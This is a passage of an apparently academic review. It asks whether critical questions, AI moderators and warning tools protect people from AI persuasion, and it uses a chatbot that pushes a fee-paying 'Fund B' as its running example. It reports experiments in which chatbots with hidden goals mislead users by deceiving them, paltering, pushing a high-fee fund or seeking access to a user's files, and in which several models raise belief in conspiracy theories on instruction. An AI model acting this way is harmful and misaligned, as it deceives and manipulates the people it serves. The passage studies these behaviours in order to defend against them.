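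The two studies suggest that rules of form don't make a speaker harmless. In the first study, the rule-bound debater was, if anything, the more persuasive one, and under PERSUASIO's protocol the models still sounded more persuasive than people. Neither set of rules requires debaters to volunteer damaging facts or includes a check on whether their assertions are true. A chatbot could follow the rules and still sell a user Fund B, and answering the user's questions might make the user trust it more.

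Persuasion under fair rules may, however, be legitimate. If a user challenges each claim, gets good answers and changes their mind, the discussion has worked. Counting every change of mind as harm would make rational persuasion impossible. The participants who re-examined their reasons arguably got what the DE model was designed to provide.

How far this defence covers the 2025 debates depends on the debater's purpose. It was instructed to argue against whatever the participant believed, so two people with opposite views would have heard opposite arguments. Its success in changing minds therefore couldn't depend on which side was right. That is acceptable in debating practice, where everyone knows the opponent has been assigned a side, but not in savings advice, where the user assumes the adviser has recommended a fund because it is good.

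### Whether a model can be a party to a discussion

A more basic objection is that a model can't take part in a critical discussion at all because it has no commitments. Monti (2026) makes a similar argument in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In Habermas's discourse ethics, people who argue in good faith can reflect on the norms that guide them and change course as a result. Monti argues that a chatbot is not a proper communicative agent, because adapting its output to what the user types isn't the same as reconsidering one's own norms.

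In formal dialogue models, a commitment store is a public list, which a program can keep as well as a person can. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, accept that conversational agents can make assertions, which people can check against the facts. They are more doubtful about promises, particularly from a system that doesn't remember its earlier conversations or can't carry out what it promised.

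The objection is strongest once the discussion is over. A person who concedes that a recommendation was misleading is expected to stop making it. The Fund B chatbot could concede the same point to one user and then send the original message to the next. The debater in the 2025 study had no standpoint of its own to give up, so "I concede" only ended the debate. The chatbot's owner could take on the commitment, for example by correcting the sales message whenever a user exposes an error in it. But then the owner is responsible, and the user is arguing with a representative that can't change the policy.

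Monti still thinks chatbots could be harmful, because they gradually reshape the language in which their users work out what they need and want. A saver who keeps hearing about "missed gains" may start to judge every decision in those terms. This influence doesn't require the chatbot to hold a standpoint, so it could also come from a partner or a moderator.

### Partners that question

The objection about commitments matters less for a system that defends nothing. Musi and colleagues propose such a system under the name "reasonable parrots". The name adapts a well-known description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns in text without understanding them. A reasonable parrot would still be a parrot, but it would help users to practise critical thinking. Three principles guide the design:

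- **Relevance:** offer arguments that fit the task and its context.
- **Responsibility:** consistently provide evidence for claims.
- **Freedom:** manage the exchange so that it encourages discussion and doesn't close it down.

Of the four characters in the prompt, the Socratic parrot challenges starting points, the Cynical parrot rebuts standpoints and arguments, the Eclectic parrot offers alternatives, and the Aristotelian parrot points out weak reasoning and fallacies. They may respond to each other and to the user, who decides when to stop.

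Ordinary ChatGPT gave only one-sided tips to the child who wanted a new smartphone. The four characters asked questions instead, which the table sorts by the stages of a critical discussion.

| Stage | With the four characters |
|---|---|
| Confrontation | The Socratic parrot asks what is wrong with the current phone |
| Opening | The Aristotelian parrot asks what objections the parents may have |
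| Argumentation | The Cynical parrot doubts that friends' phones are a good reason, and the Eclectic parrot asks about practical uses |
| Concluding | The published exchanges stop before this stage |

The questions are an improvement, but the characters are not quite neutral. In the ChatGPT version, the Eclectic parrot suggests that practical benefits might make "a stronger case to your parents", which helps the child to win the argument even though the child may not need a phone. A partner that did the same with Fund B might help a user to find better reasons for a purchase they should not make. The prompt also leaves out part of the principle of responsibility, since the characters are instructed to challenge, rebut and suggest, but are not required to give evidence for their claims.

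Musi and colleagues illustrated their proposal with one short exchange from each of three models. ChatGPT and Claude used all four characters, while Llama used two. No users tried the system, so it is unknown whether it improves anyone's reasoning. De Wynter and Yuan's comments offer only indirect support, because their debater asked probing questions while also trying to win.

### When a moderator should step in

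Online platforms mostly use "moderation" to mean flagging or removing posts. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas et al., 2025) distinguishes this from facilitation, in which someone takes an active part to improve the discussion. A facilitator may explain the rules, summarise the main points, invite quiet people to speak or help someone to express an argument better. Human facilitators usually start with mild measures like these and use penalties only as a last resort.

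According to this survey, language models can do many of these jobs, including summarising, tracking who has spoken and suggesting politer wording. It is less clear whether this changes how people treat each other. In a 2024 experiment by Cho and colleagues, models moderated live discussions using prompts based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The models adapted their instructions to individual users but did not by themselves make participants more cooperative or respectful. Korre and colleagues also warn that human facilitators are supposed to be neutral, while models have political and social biases that can grow during a discussion.

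Timing is another weakness of model moderators. Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate*, gave six-comment discussion excerpts to ten people and six openly available models, and asked whether a facilitator should step in. Most of the people usually chose to stay out. The models chose to step in far more often and were more confident in their decisions.

The people weren't necessarily right to be cautious. They were specialists in computational social science with some training for the task, and there was no agreed right answer. But a moderator that keeps interrupting can obstruct the discussion it is meant to protect. Small classifiers trained on earlier discussions were better than the prompted models at predicting when a human facilitator would speak, although they weren't very accurate either.

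### Moderators in controlled experiments

Two of the best tests use a hidden-profile task, in which a group must choose the best of several options but each member has only some of the facts. The group can find the right answer only if members share what they alone know.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single message encouraging them to share information, and others had either another participant or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it.

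In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose a job candidate. GPT-5 followed the conversation and, after new messages, scored three possible actions from 0 to 100: summarising, nudging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate when the group was agreeing too fast. It acted only if the highest score was above 70. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others it wrote to each member privately. It was never told which candidate was best.

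Two other experiments used questions without a correct answer. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three divided real donations among charities. The larger of its two studies, with 225 groups, compared groups that had no facilitator, groups with a facilitator that summarised, and groups with one that looked for specific failures, such as agreement without reasons. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a program called ArgumentBot joined ten-minute discussions about AI in healthcare and added arguments that nobody had raised.

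None of these teams built its moderator from the ten rules of critical discussion, so the third column of the table gives only the closest match.

| Study | What the moderator promoted | Closest rule | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alsobay and colleagues | Contributions from everyone and a running tally of pros and cons | Freedom | Groups shared more information but did not make better decisions |
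| Córdova and colleagues | Summaries, contributions from quiet members and doubts about early agreement | Freedom | Correct group decisions rose from 32.6% to 56.5% |
| Parisi and colleagues, failure-spotting version | Reasons for proposals and engagement with other people's views | Burden of proof | No significant gain in agreement, but the donations shifted |
| ArgumentBot | Arguments the group had missed | None | A wider range of arguments, even when people knew it was an AI |

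All four moderators mostly encouraged good contributions. None had the job of ruling that a speaker had committed a fallacy. A moderator that used current fallacy detectors to do this would often object to sound arguments.

Several differences in design could explain why the two hidden-profile studies reached different conclusions about decisions. Alsobay and colleagues arranged the facts so that every member initially favoured the same wrong city. In the later study, members' facts pointed to different candidates, which gave them a reason to compare what they knew. The later study also used a newer model, smaller groups, better timing and a devil's advocate. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

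The gain in the later study is also hard to interpret because a group's decision counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high in groups with a moderator, so some of the improvement may come from a doubtful third member joining two who were already right. Groups that shared a public moderator disclosed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a moderator. Groups with private moderators did not disclose significantly more than groups without one, yet they made just as many correct decisions as groups with a public moderator.

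A hidden fee resembles the private facts in these tasks because one party knows something that the others need. But the participants wanted to reach a good decision together, and in the later study they earned a bonus for it, whereas the owner of the Fund B chatbot earns more by keeping quiet about the fee. A nudge to share information may fail on a seller with a reason to hide it, even if it works on a forgetful colleague. None of the four experiments included a participant whose task was to mislead the group.

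The charity experiment raises a different concern, that a moderator may influence the outcome without taking a side. The share of donations going to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the failure-spotting moderator than without one, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the moderators repeated people's proposals, including unusual ones, and so gave them extra weight. The finding was exploratory, and the explanation comes from reading transcripts. The shift is a problem because nobody chose its direction or could tell from the discussion that it was happening. A shift is not in itself a fault, since a moderator that asks for reasons should be expected to change some decisions.

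Participants preferred having a moderator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts don't support this. With a moderator, the number of turns varied between members about as much as without one, and people wrote 14 messages per discussion instead of 15. Agreement didn't improve significantly either, though groups without a moderator already agreed so closely that they had little room to improve.

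## The argument that critical questions protect against manipulation

Much of the interest in critical questions comes from the hope that they protect people. Calvo Figueras and Agerri first proposed generating them as a response to misinformation, partly because one can use a question to point out missing information without taking a side where people disagree about the truth.

But pointing to missing information doesn't by itself make a listener safer. The argument for protection needs six premises:

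1. The manipulation shows in the wording of the argument.
2. A model can find the weak point.
3. The question reaches the listener before the decision.
4. The listener can look for an answer, and will.
5. Sound arguments do not lose as much credit as manipulative ones.
6. The questioner is independent of the manipulator.

If all six hold, critical questions are a safeguard. Premises 1 to 4 form a chain, so small failures add up:

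P(protected) = P(shows) × P(found, if it shows) × P(in time, if found) × P(answered, if in time)

If each of the four steps had an invented success rate of 80%, the tool would protect listeners from about 41% of manipulative messages (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). It would fail on more than half of them, even though it worked fairly well at each step.

### What the wording shows

Some of the manipulation in the Fund B message is visible in its wording. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) counted eight manipulative cues in a model's replies, including pressure to conform and false urgency. "Most of our clients already hold it" could well count as pressure to conform and "today" as false urgency, but the message never mentions the fee.

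Critical questions have an advantage here over a search for suspicious wording because they come from the type of argument, so they can cover things the speaker never mentioned. The standard question about an expert's bias applies to every appeal to expertise, and asking it about the chatbot as well as the analysts leads to the fee. The questioner only has to recognize the type of argument from the wording, even if the fault isn't visible in it. An honest adviser gets the same question, though, so only the answer can distinguish an honest adviser from a manipulative one.

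A false statistic can be just as hard to spot. Suppose the message added that Fund B had gained 14% a year when the true figure was 4%. A check for fallacies would find nothing wrong, because the sentence has the same form with either number. Asking what evidence supports the figure would test it directly, but would expose the lie only if the user could find the true number.

Akbulut and colleagues' results suggest that obvious cues don't reliably show whether manipulation works. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, America and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and the model had a hidden goal of promoting one of the funds. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative cues in one version, and not to deceive or invent facts in another. A control group read one-sided information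 cards.

Both versions led more people than the cards did to switch their preference between the funds and to stake a bonus on their choice. The instruction to manipulate produced a significant further gain on only one of four measures. In the studies on public policy, it raised the share of replies with a manipulative cue from 8.8% to 30.3% without significantly changing what people believed or did. The team counted cues only in the policy conversations, so the number in the finance conversations is unknown. Still, the model that was told not to deceive was persuasive, and because it secretly favoured one fund, it was much like an adviser with an undisclosed fee.

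Manipulation can also consist almost entirely of true statements. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to fact-checking. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory. When instructed to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief by 4.6 points, although just 5.9% of its checked claims were false. It picked out suggestive facts and left out their context, a practice researchers call paltering.

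Paltering need not break any of the ten discussion rules, and someone who checks the claims one by one may find nothing to correct. Critical questions work better in principle, because a question such as whether other experts agree brings in the kind of information that a palterer leaves out.

### Persuasion through factual claims

Conversations with AI can also weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with GPT-4 for three rounds. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

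| Version | What was different | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The AI argued with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The conversation was about half as long | 13.8 |
| Adversarial | Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| Overt | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| No Facts | The AI had to do without evidence and counterargument | 3.8 |

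Only the No Facts version was clearly weaker than the baseline. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so it may have missed smaller effects from the other changes. Two further versions, which changed how the researchers measured belief, also made no clear difference.

The name "No Facts" is slightly misleading, because the prompt also banned rationality, critical thinking, alternative explanations and any other persuasion by reasons. The model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead, and made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Costello, Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that they removed several features at once, so the result can't separate the effect of facts from that of reasoning. In the transcripts, they also found that larger falls in belief were associated with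 factual rebuttal and cited sources, but not with rapport or storytelling, though this evidence is only correlational.

The study suggests that AI persuasion works largely through factual claims and the arguments built on them. The AI in that study was mostly arguing people out of false beliefs, but the GPT-4o that promoted conspiracy theories also made about a dozen checkable claims per conversation. When it had no instruction to be accurate, 22.8% of those claims were false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues conclude that material persuades people if it looks like fact, because listeners can't check it during the conversation.

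So checking only the form of reasoning isn't enough to protect against manipulation. A program that names schemes or looks for fallacies examines how claims connect. If much of the persuasion comes from the claims, a manipulator can reason soundly from a false number. A stricter detector wouldn't help, and current detectors already flag many sound arguments. Form still matters, since the No Facts prompt removed reasoning as well as facts, and bad reasoning may well mislead people.

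Critical questions are only partly a check on an argument's form, because the form determines which question to ask but the answer has to come from evidence.

### Finding the weak point in time

Even the best entry in the 2025 contest often failed to write a useful question. Current models are much more capable, but finding the weak point of an argument often takes a fact that the questioner doesn't have.

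Models can identify many doubtful claims. The accuracy instruction cut GPT-4o's share of false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%, so the model must have had some ability to tell its true claims from its false ones. A questioner with the same ability could ask for evidence where it is most likely to be missing. This would probably work best on well-known subjects such as the moon landing. A model is unlikely to have information about a private fee arrangement, so with Fund B it would have to rely on the standard questions, which might not reveal the fee.

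The question also has to be asked in time, and persuasion can be quick. In a second experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, with GPT-5.2, a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for an unrelated chat. The Fund B example is also a single message, and it calls for a decision today.

A late question might still be useful, because people can change their minds back. After GPT-4o promoted a conspiracy theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below where it started. But this correction came immediately and identified the specific errors, whereas a critical question doesn't identify errors. A saver who changes their mind about Fund B a week later may also have to pay to withdraw their money.

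### Whether listeners question an adviser

A question protects a listener only if it leads them to an answer or makes them hold back. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how people treat a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions about science, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations it was always right, always wrong or right half the time. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

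The table shows how often participants adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation. Those who got feedback learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Participants' view before the fifth conversation | Feedback | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
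| Confident and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

When people got no feedback, a model that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. The ten-point gap in the last row could easily be due to chance. Trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when people saw proof of mistakes. A Fund B user also lacks feedback, since it may take years to find out whether the advice was good.

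Across all four experiments, participants asked for evidence, requested clarification or tested the adviser's logic in about half of the conversations, and they openly disagreed in 31%. But the instructions had warned them that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically, so these figures don't show how often people question an adviser unprompted. Participants were also not supposed to use outside sources, and Jones and colleagues excluded those who admitted doing so, so the experiments reveal little about whether people would check an answer elsewhere if they could.

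Critical questions work by raising doubts, but participants sometimes doubted the advice and followed it anyway. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong model as incorrect more often than the always-right one, yet adopted both models' answers equally often. In the first, they rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, and 61% still followed its advice.

They were also bad at telling mistakes from deliberate deception. Those who had used the always-wrong model thought it about as likely that it had made errors as that somebody had instructed it to mislead them. Similarly, a saver who catches a wrong figure in the Fund B chatbot's reply might assume it was a careless mistake and not consider who profits from the sale.

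One result is more encouraging for critical questions. People who liked effortful thinking were harder to persuade, while those who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were not. If willingness to think matters more than expertise, a prompt to think could help a novice. But liking effortful thinking is a lasting trait, and nobody knows whether a question on a screen can have the same effect. The study's participants also had no money at stake, and a person moving their savings may take more care.

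### What doubt costs a sound argument

Even when a sound argument has good answers to critical questions, its success under questioning depends on how many listeners look for those answers. Suppose 100 savers receive an honest recommendation, another 100 receive the Fund B message, and a critical question makes 40 people in each group hesitate. Assume that the hesitant savers who look for an answer find the truth and that the others do not follow the advice.

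| Of the 40 who hesitate | Customers the honest adviser loses | Customers Fund B loses |
|---|---|---|
| All look for an answer | 0 | 40 |
| Ten look | 30 | 40 |
| None look | 40 | 40 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the fifth premise depends on the fourth. If few people look for answers, questions hurt honest and dishonest advisers almost equally.

Discussing the matter with the adviser may not reveal whether the adviser is arguing for the truth. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the model's record couldn't affect the comparison. Among participants who were 90% confident in their first answer, a model arguing for the truth succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than one arguing for a falsehood. Among those who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. People with little idea of the answer were about as easy to persuade of a falsehood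 as of the truth, and most savers know little about a new fund.

The accuracy instruction that Costello, Pelrine and colleagues gave GPT-4o came closer to what a safeguard should do. It cut the effect of promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds, while arguing against them remained about as effective as before. The model refused to promote the theory in about 15% of conversations, which accounts for part of the reduction.

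This safeguard depends on whoever controls the speaker. The owner of the Fund B chatbot has no reason to add such an instruction. The model's developer could build in similar behaviour, but not all do. When researchers told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories and lowered belief by 14 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised it by 16 to 23 points. A dishonest seller could choose one of those three. Critical questions from an outside source have the advantage of not requiring the seller's cooperation.

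### Who asks the questions

That advantage disappears if the seller also supplies the questions. Fund B's owner could add a button that generates fair critical questions about the fund's past returns, its risks and the analysts' record, but none about the fee. A user who worked through them might feel they had tested the advice properly. A tool from the user's bank would be independent of Fund B's owner, but the bank may have its own funds to sell.

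A questioner can also cast doubt on true claims. If a regulator issues an accurate warning about Fund B, the chatbot could respond by asking who funds the regulator, what its evidence is and whether other experts agree. The chatbot would be saying nothing false, and its questions all resemble standard ones. A questioner can ask most of the standard questions about expertise without supporting them, so casting doubt takes much less work than removing it. A hostile questioner can also respond to each answer with another question.

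Akbulut and colleagues found some evidence that doubt can help a manipulator. In their policy conversations, people were more likely to move towards the model's side when it had made them doubt their environment, while appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. These are correlations, so doubt may not have caused the change, and the team did not adjust for the number of comparisons.

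Walton's requirement that the remaining questions have support would rule out some insinuations, as would Calvo Figueras and Agerri's ban on new concepts. But these limits also make it harder for a Fund B user to ask about a fee. If the rules are loose enough for this user to ask about a real hidden interest, they will also let a dishonest questioner hint at one that doesn't exist.

### Prepared answers

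The best objection to this argument is that critical questions may help a well-prepared manipulator. The standard lists of questions are public, so a manipulator can prepare answers. Fund B's owner could have the chatbot name real analysts, quote their figures accurately and say truthfully that nobody pays the analysts. On Walton's view, answered questions strengthen an argument, so the recommendation would then deserve more trust, even though the user still wouldn't know about the fee. The model that debated under formal rules was also, if anything, more persuasive than ordinary ChatGPT.

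The reply is that a good question makes manipulation riskier. Until the user asks whether anyone behind the recommendation gains from the sale, the owner only has to keep quiet about it, which breaks no rule. Once the user asks, the chatbot has to admit it, dodge the question or lie. An admission gives the user the missing fact, and the user can see a dodge. A lie puts a false statement on record, and false statements are easier to identify than misleading ones. When Jones and colleagues had two people label the same conversations, the two agreed more on which statements were false (kappa 0.76) than on which were misleading (kappa 0.36).

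The reply is more convincing for someone who reads the transcript later than for the user in the conversation. Between 41% and 89% of the claims that Claude, Gemini and Grok made for conspiracy theories were false, and participants still moved towards believing the theories. A regulator who finds the chatbot's denial of the fee has proof of deception, but the saver who received that denial may have been reassured by it.

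## Experiments in which AI warns or questions people

The most direct test of whether critical questions protect people is to show the questions to people whom a chatbot is trying to mislead. Researchers have run experiments close to this, giving people questions, fallacy labels, warnings about manipulation, or training beforehand, and then recording what they believed or chose.

A fall in the manipulator's success is only half of the result that matters, because the same help may also put people off honest advice. One number combines the two:

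discernment = (share of people who follow sound advice) − (share who follow manipulative advice)

If a tool makes the honest adviser and the manipulator lose the same share of followers, discernment is unchanged, however large that share is. Most of these experiments had no honest adviser, so they can't measure discernment.

### Questions and fallacy labels

*Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) describes a browser extension of the same name. It scans a web page and highlights passages that seem to contain one of five fallacies: a personal attack, an appeal to authority, popularity or emotion, or a doubtful claim about causes. Hovering over a highlight shows an explanation. One button suggests search queries and briefly summarizes what the web has on each, and another shows questions that challenge the passage. If the Fund B message were on a web page, the extension might highlight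 "Most of our clients already hold it" and suggest a search for the fund's past returns.

Eighteen people tried the extension on Reddit posts about subjects such as population decline and weight loss. No AI was trying to manipulate them. Each person did one task with the extension and one without it. They had 15 minutes to pick two dubious passages and write a comment on each for later readers.

With the extension, participants started 4.1 searches on average instead of 2.9 and looked at more results. Several said they read more attentively, and workload ratings hardly differed between the two tasks. But the extra searches include clicks on ready-made queries, and participants opened fewer links in their browser (1.1 instead of 2.6). Some may have read the extension's summaries instead of the sources. The comments followed much the same pattern in both tasks, and Lim and colleagues didn't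 measure whether participants got better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

The extension's fallacy labels were right about 84% of the time in a test on 630 items, and the extension showed this figure to its users. Most of the items were fallacies from student quizzes. The 99 items without a fallacy were statements of scientific fact, which look nothing like bad arguments. So the test doesn't show how often the extension would flag a sound argument, and other detectors have done badly on sound arguments.

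In the interviews, participants described several possible side effects. Three thought they had dismissed a claim as false just because it contained a fallacy. One worried that readers would trust whatever the extension left unmarked. That would be a serious problem with Fund B, since no program can highlight a fee that the message doesn't mention. Another participant said, "I like a simple answer," and disliked getting more and more questions.

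People who get less enjoyment from effortful thinking used the extension more. This is mildly encouraging, because Jones and colleagues found such people easier to persuade, but a correlation among 18 people could easily disappear in a larger sample.

The extension combines questions with labels and searches, so the study can't isolate the effect of the questions. A 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, comes closer to doing so. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), people in that experiment showed better discernment when an AI put its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation or when they received no feedback. The comparison with explanations suggests that the question did more than pass on the AI's view.

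Earlier work cited in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason, since people whom an AI told the answer said they went along with it because the AI sounded knowledgeable. But the 2023 experiment concerned logical discernment, whereas a Fund B user also has to deal with a seller who can reply to the question.

### Private warnings about an adviser

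In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make four decisions, discussing each with an AI adviser. Two of the advisers were honest and two had a hidden goal. Some participants also received notes from a second AI that followed the conversation. Each note gave a risk level, explained the concern in two or three sentences and suggested one action. The adviser never saw the notes, and participants could ignore them.

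One of the four scenarios closely resembles Fund B. A broker helps the user choose between three funds, and the manipulative version pushes a fund that is not the best choice but earns the broker a high fee. In one conversation, the note pointed out that the broker was playing down the funds' expected value and advised the user to stick to their own calculations.

The manipulative advisers got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without notes and 30.4% of the time with them. The table shows how this varied, and the effect of the notes when the adviser was honest.

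| Decision | What the manipulative AI wanted | Fall in its success | Notes about an honest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | A fund with a high broker fee | 45 points | Treated advice to maximise expected returns as possible manipulation |
| File access | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 points | Led users to offer narrower access |
| Board pitch | A bold strategy with a worse likely payoff | 38 points | Steered more users to the better strategy |
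| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 points, not significant | Mistook a fair discussion of the candidates for steering |

Hiring may be harder because weighing two candidates is a matter of judgement, with no sum that the user can check.

Across the four scenarios, people with an honest adviser made the right decision 8.6 points less often when they received notes. Discernment therefore rose by 35.0 − 8.6 = 26.4 points, and by that standard the notes are a safeguard. This is the only experiment in the group that measured both parts of that calculation for the same warning.

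The 8.6-point loss is an uncertain estimate. Participants had about 240 conversations with honest advisers in all. If the notes accompanied half of those, the margin of error is roughly 10 points either way, so the true loss could be close to zero or about twice as large.

Whether the trade is worth making also depends on how common manipulation is. Let *q* be the share of advisers who are manipulative. Per 100 conversations, the notes prevented 35.0 bad decisions with a manipulative adviser and spoiled 8.6 good ones with an honest adviser. The two balance when

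35.0*q* = 8.6(1 − *q*), so *q* ≈ 0.20

If falling for manipulation is as bad as missing good advice, the notes do more harm than good when fewer than one in five advisers are manipulative. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold drops to about one in forty. A bank whose customers rarely meet a dishonest chatbot might reasonably decide against the notes, while someone dealing with unsolicited investment offers might want them.

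It is unclear whether people responded to the explanations or just to the alarm. Wachowiak and colleagues tested this with language models playing the user. The manipulator succeeded 23 points less often when the notes explained the problem than when they only warned of risk. However, the simulated users generally followed the notes much more closely than people did, so this is weak evidence about people.

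Two features of the experiment made the second AI's job easier than it would be with Fund B. Participants in the investment scenario had the figures they needed to compare the funds, so a note could prompt them to check their own calculations, but the Fund B user has no figures. The second AI was also told to look for inconsistent claims and for pressure, such as false urgency and guilt. It would probably flag "You should move your savings today", but a calmer chatbot that didn't mention the fee would give it much less to detect.

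### Warnings with a prompt to reflect

AI Watchdog's alerts are closer to critical questions than those notes are. An animated dog beside the chat window barks when a classifier detects one of five manipulative patterns in the chatbot's message: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in a topic the user never raised, and encouraging something harmful. The alert names the suspected pattern and adds a prompt, written for that message, to reconsider the exchange.

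Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people, in five groups of 30, plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot used each pattern once per task, and each time the participants could follow its suggestion or not.

| What participants received | Manipulative suggestions they followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% |
| A briefing on the five patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
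| The same briefing, plus writing a manipulative message themselves | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| The same warnings, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings did significantly better than no intervention. This doesn't show that they are the best option, because groups of 30 are small. Both briefings came fairly close to significance, and the difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance. There is no sign that the compulsory reply helped. Making people type a reply evidently doesn't guarantee that they look for an answer.

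One choice was between two hotels. The chatbot described the first warmly and the second in one plain sentence, although the second was cheaper and had better ratings. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw warnings they could dismiss. Both hotels' Google listings were linked, so anyone who became suspicious could quickly check which was better, whereas the Fund B user has no similar links.

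People resisted the manipulation without appearing to notice much of it. They could flag any message they thought manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. Those who saw warnings didn't report more manipulation afterwards than those who saw none. This is encouraging for a tool whose users never learn to name a fallacy, but it doesn't show how the warnings worked. They may have made people check the chatbot's suggestions, or just made people less inclined to agree with it.

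The experiment didn't include an honest chatbot, which would have helped to settle this. Some of the suggestions that people rejected may have been good, such as the one the chatbot made after complimenting the user in the flattery case. The classifier also raised false alarms. In the group with dismissable warnings, about a third of the alerts followed messages in which the script had planned no manipulation. Participants also made choices after some of these neutral messages, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report whether the alerts changed those choices.

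### Labels that reveal the hidden aim

In the largest of the warning experiments, 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic of their choice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging a person who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave about half of the participants an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might influence a reader and the hidden incentive it might serve.

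Participants rated their belief in a claim before and after the conversation. Without DISARM, they moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points with it. The difference was 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 16.

This result shows the effect of nearly perfect information, because the tags came from the manipulator itself, which had to record its tactic and incentive before it wrote each reply. In the Fund B case, using DISARM would mean that the chatbot attached a note about its owner's fee to its own sales message. A real manipulator would not cooperate. When Smith and colleagues tried a separate classifier, its labels hardly agreed with those of two human annotators (kappa no higher than 0.11), and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

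Even that note might not be enough. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that the AI was steering them towards sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect. Smith and colleagues cite older research in which disclosing a conflict of interest sometimes made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. DISARM may have done better because it explained how each tactic worked as well as the chatbot's goal, but the experiment didn't test DISARM's parts separately.

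What the DISARM group typed is interesting in its own right, because nobody had told them how to respond. Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 of the group's messages, including those from before the notice appeared:

| What the message did | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on cooperatively | 747 | 38.8% |
| Questioned the chatbot's reasoning or consistency | 244 | 12.7% |
| Objected that the advice didn't fit the user's situation or values | 232 | 12.0% |
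| Asked for the other side or for alternatives | 106 | 5.5% |
| Accused the chatbot of a general bias or agenda | 61 | 3.2% |
| Asked for sources or proof | 21 | 1.1% |

People who had been warned seldom asked for evidence, even if all 21 requests for sources or proof came after the notice. Most lists of critical questions include asking for evidence among the first steps, so a tool that supplied that question might add something to a warning. People who argued back about the content also shifted their beliefs slightly less, but the correlation is weak, and they may have been harder to persuade to begin with.

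By the end of this study, after everyone had learned about the deception, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than at the start. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used DISARM. That is a reasonable response to a dishonest chatbot, but these people may also become more suspicious of honest ones. The study could not test that possibility because it, too, had no honest chatbot.

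### Training beforehand

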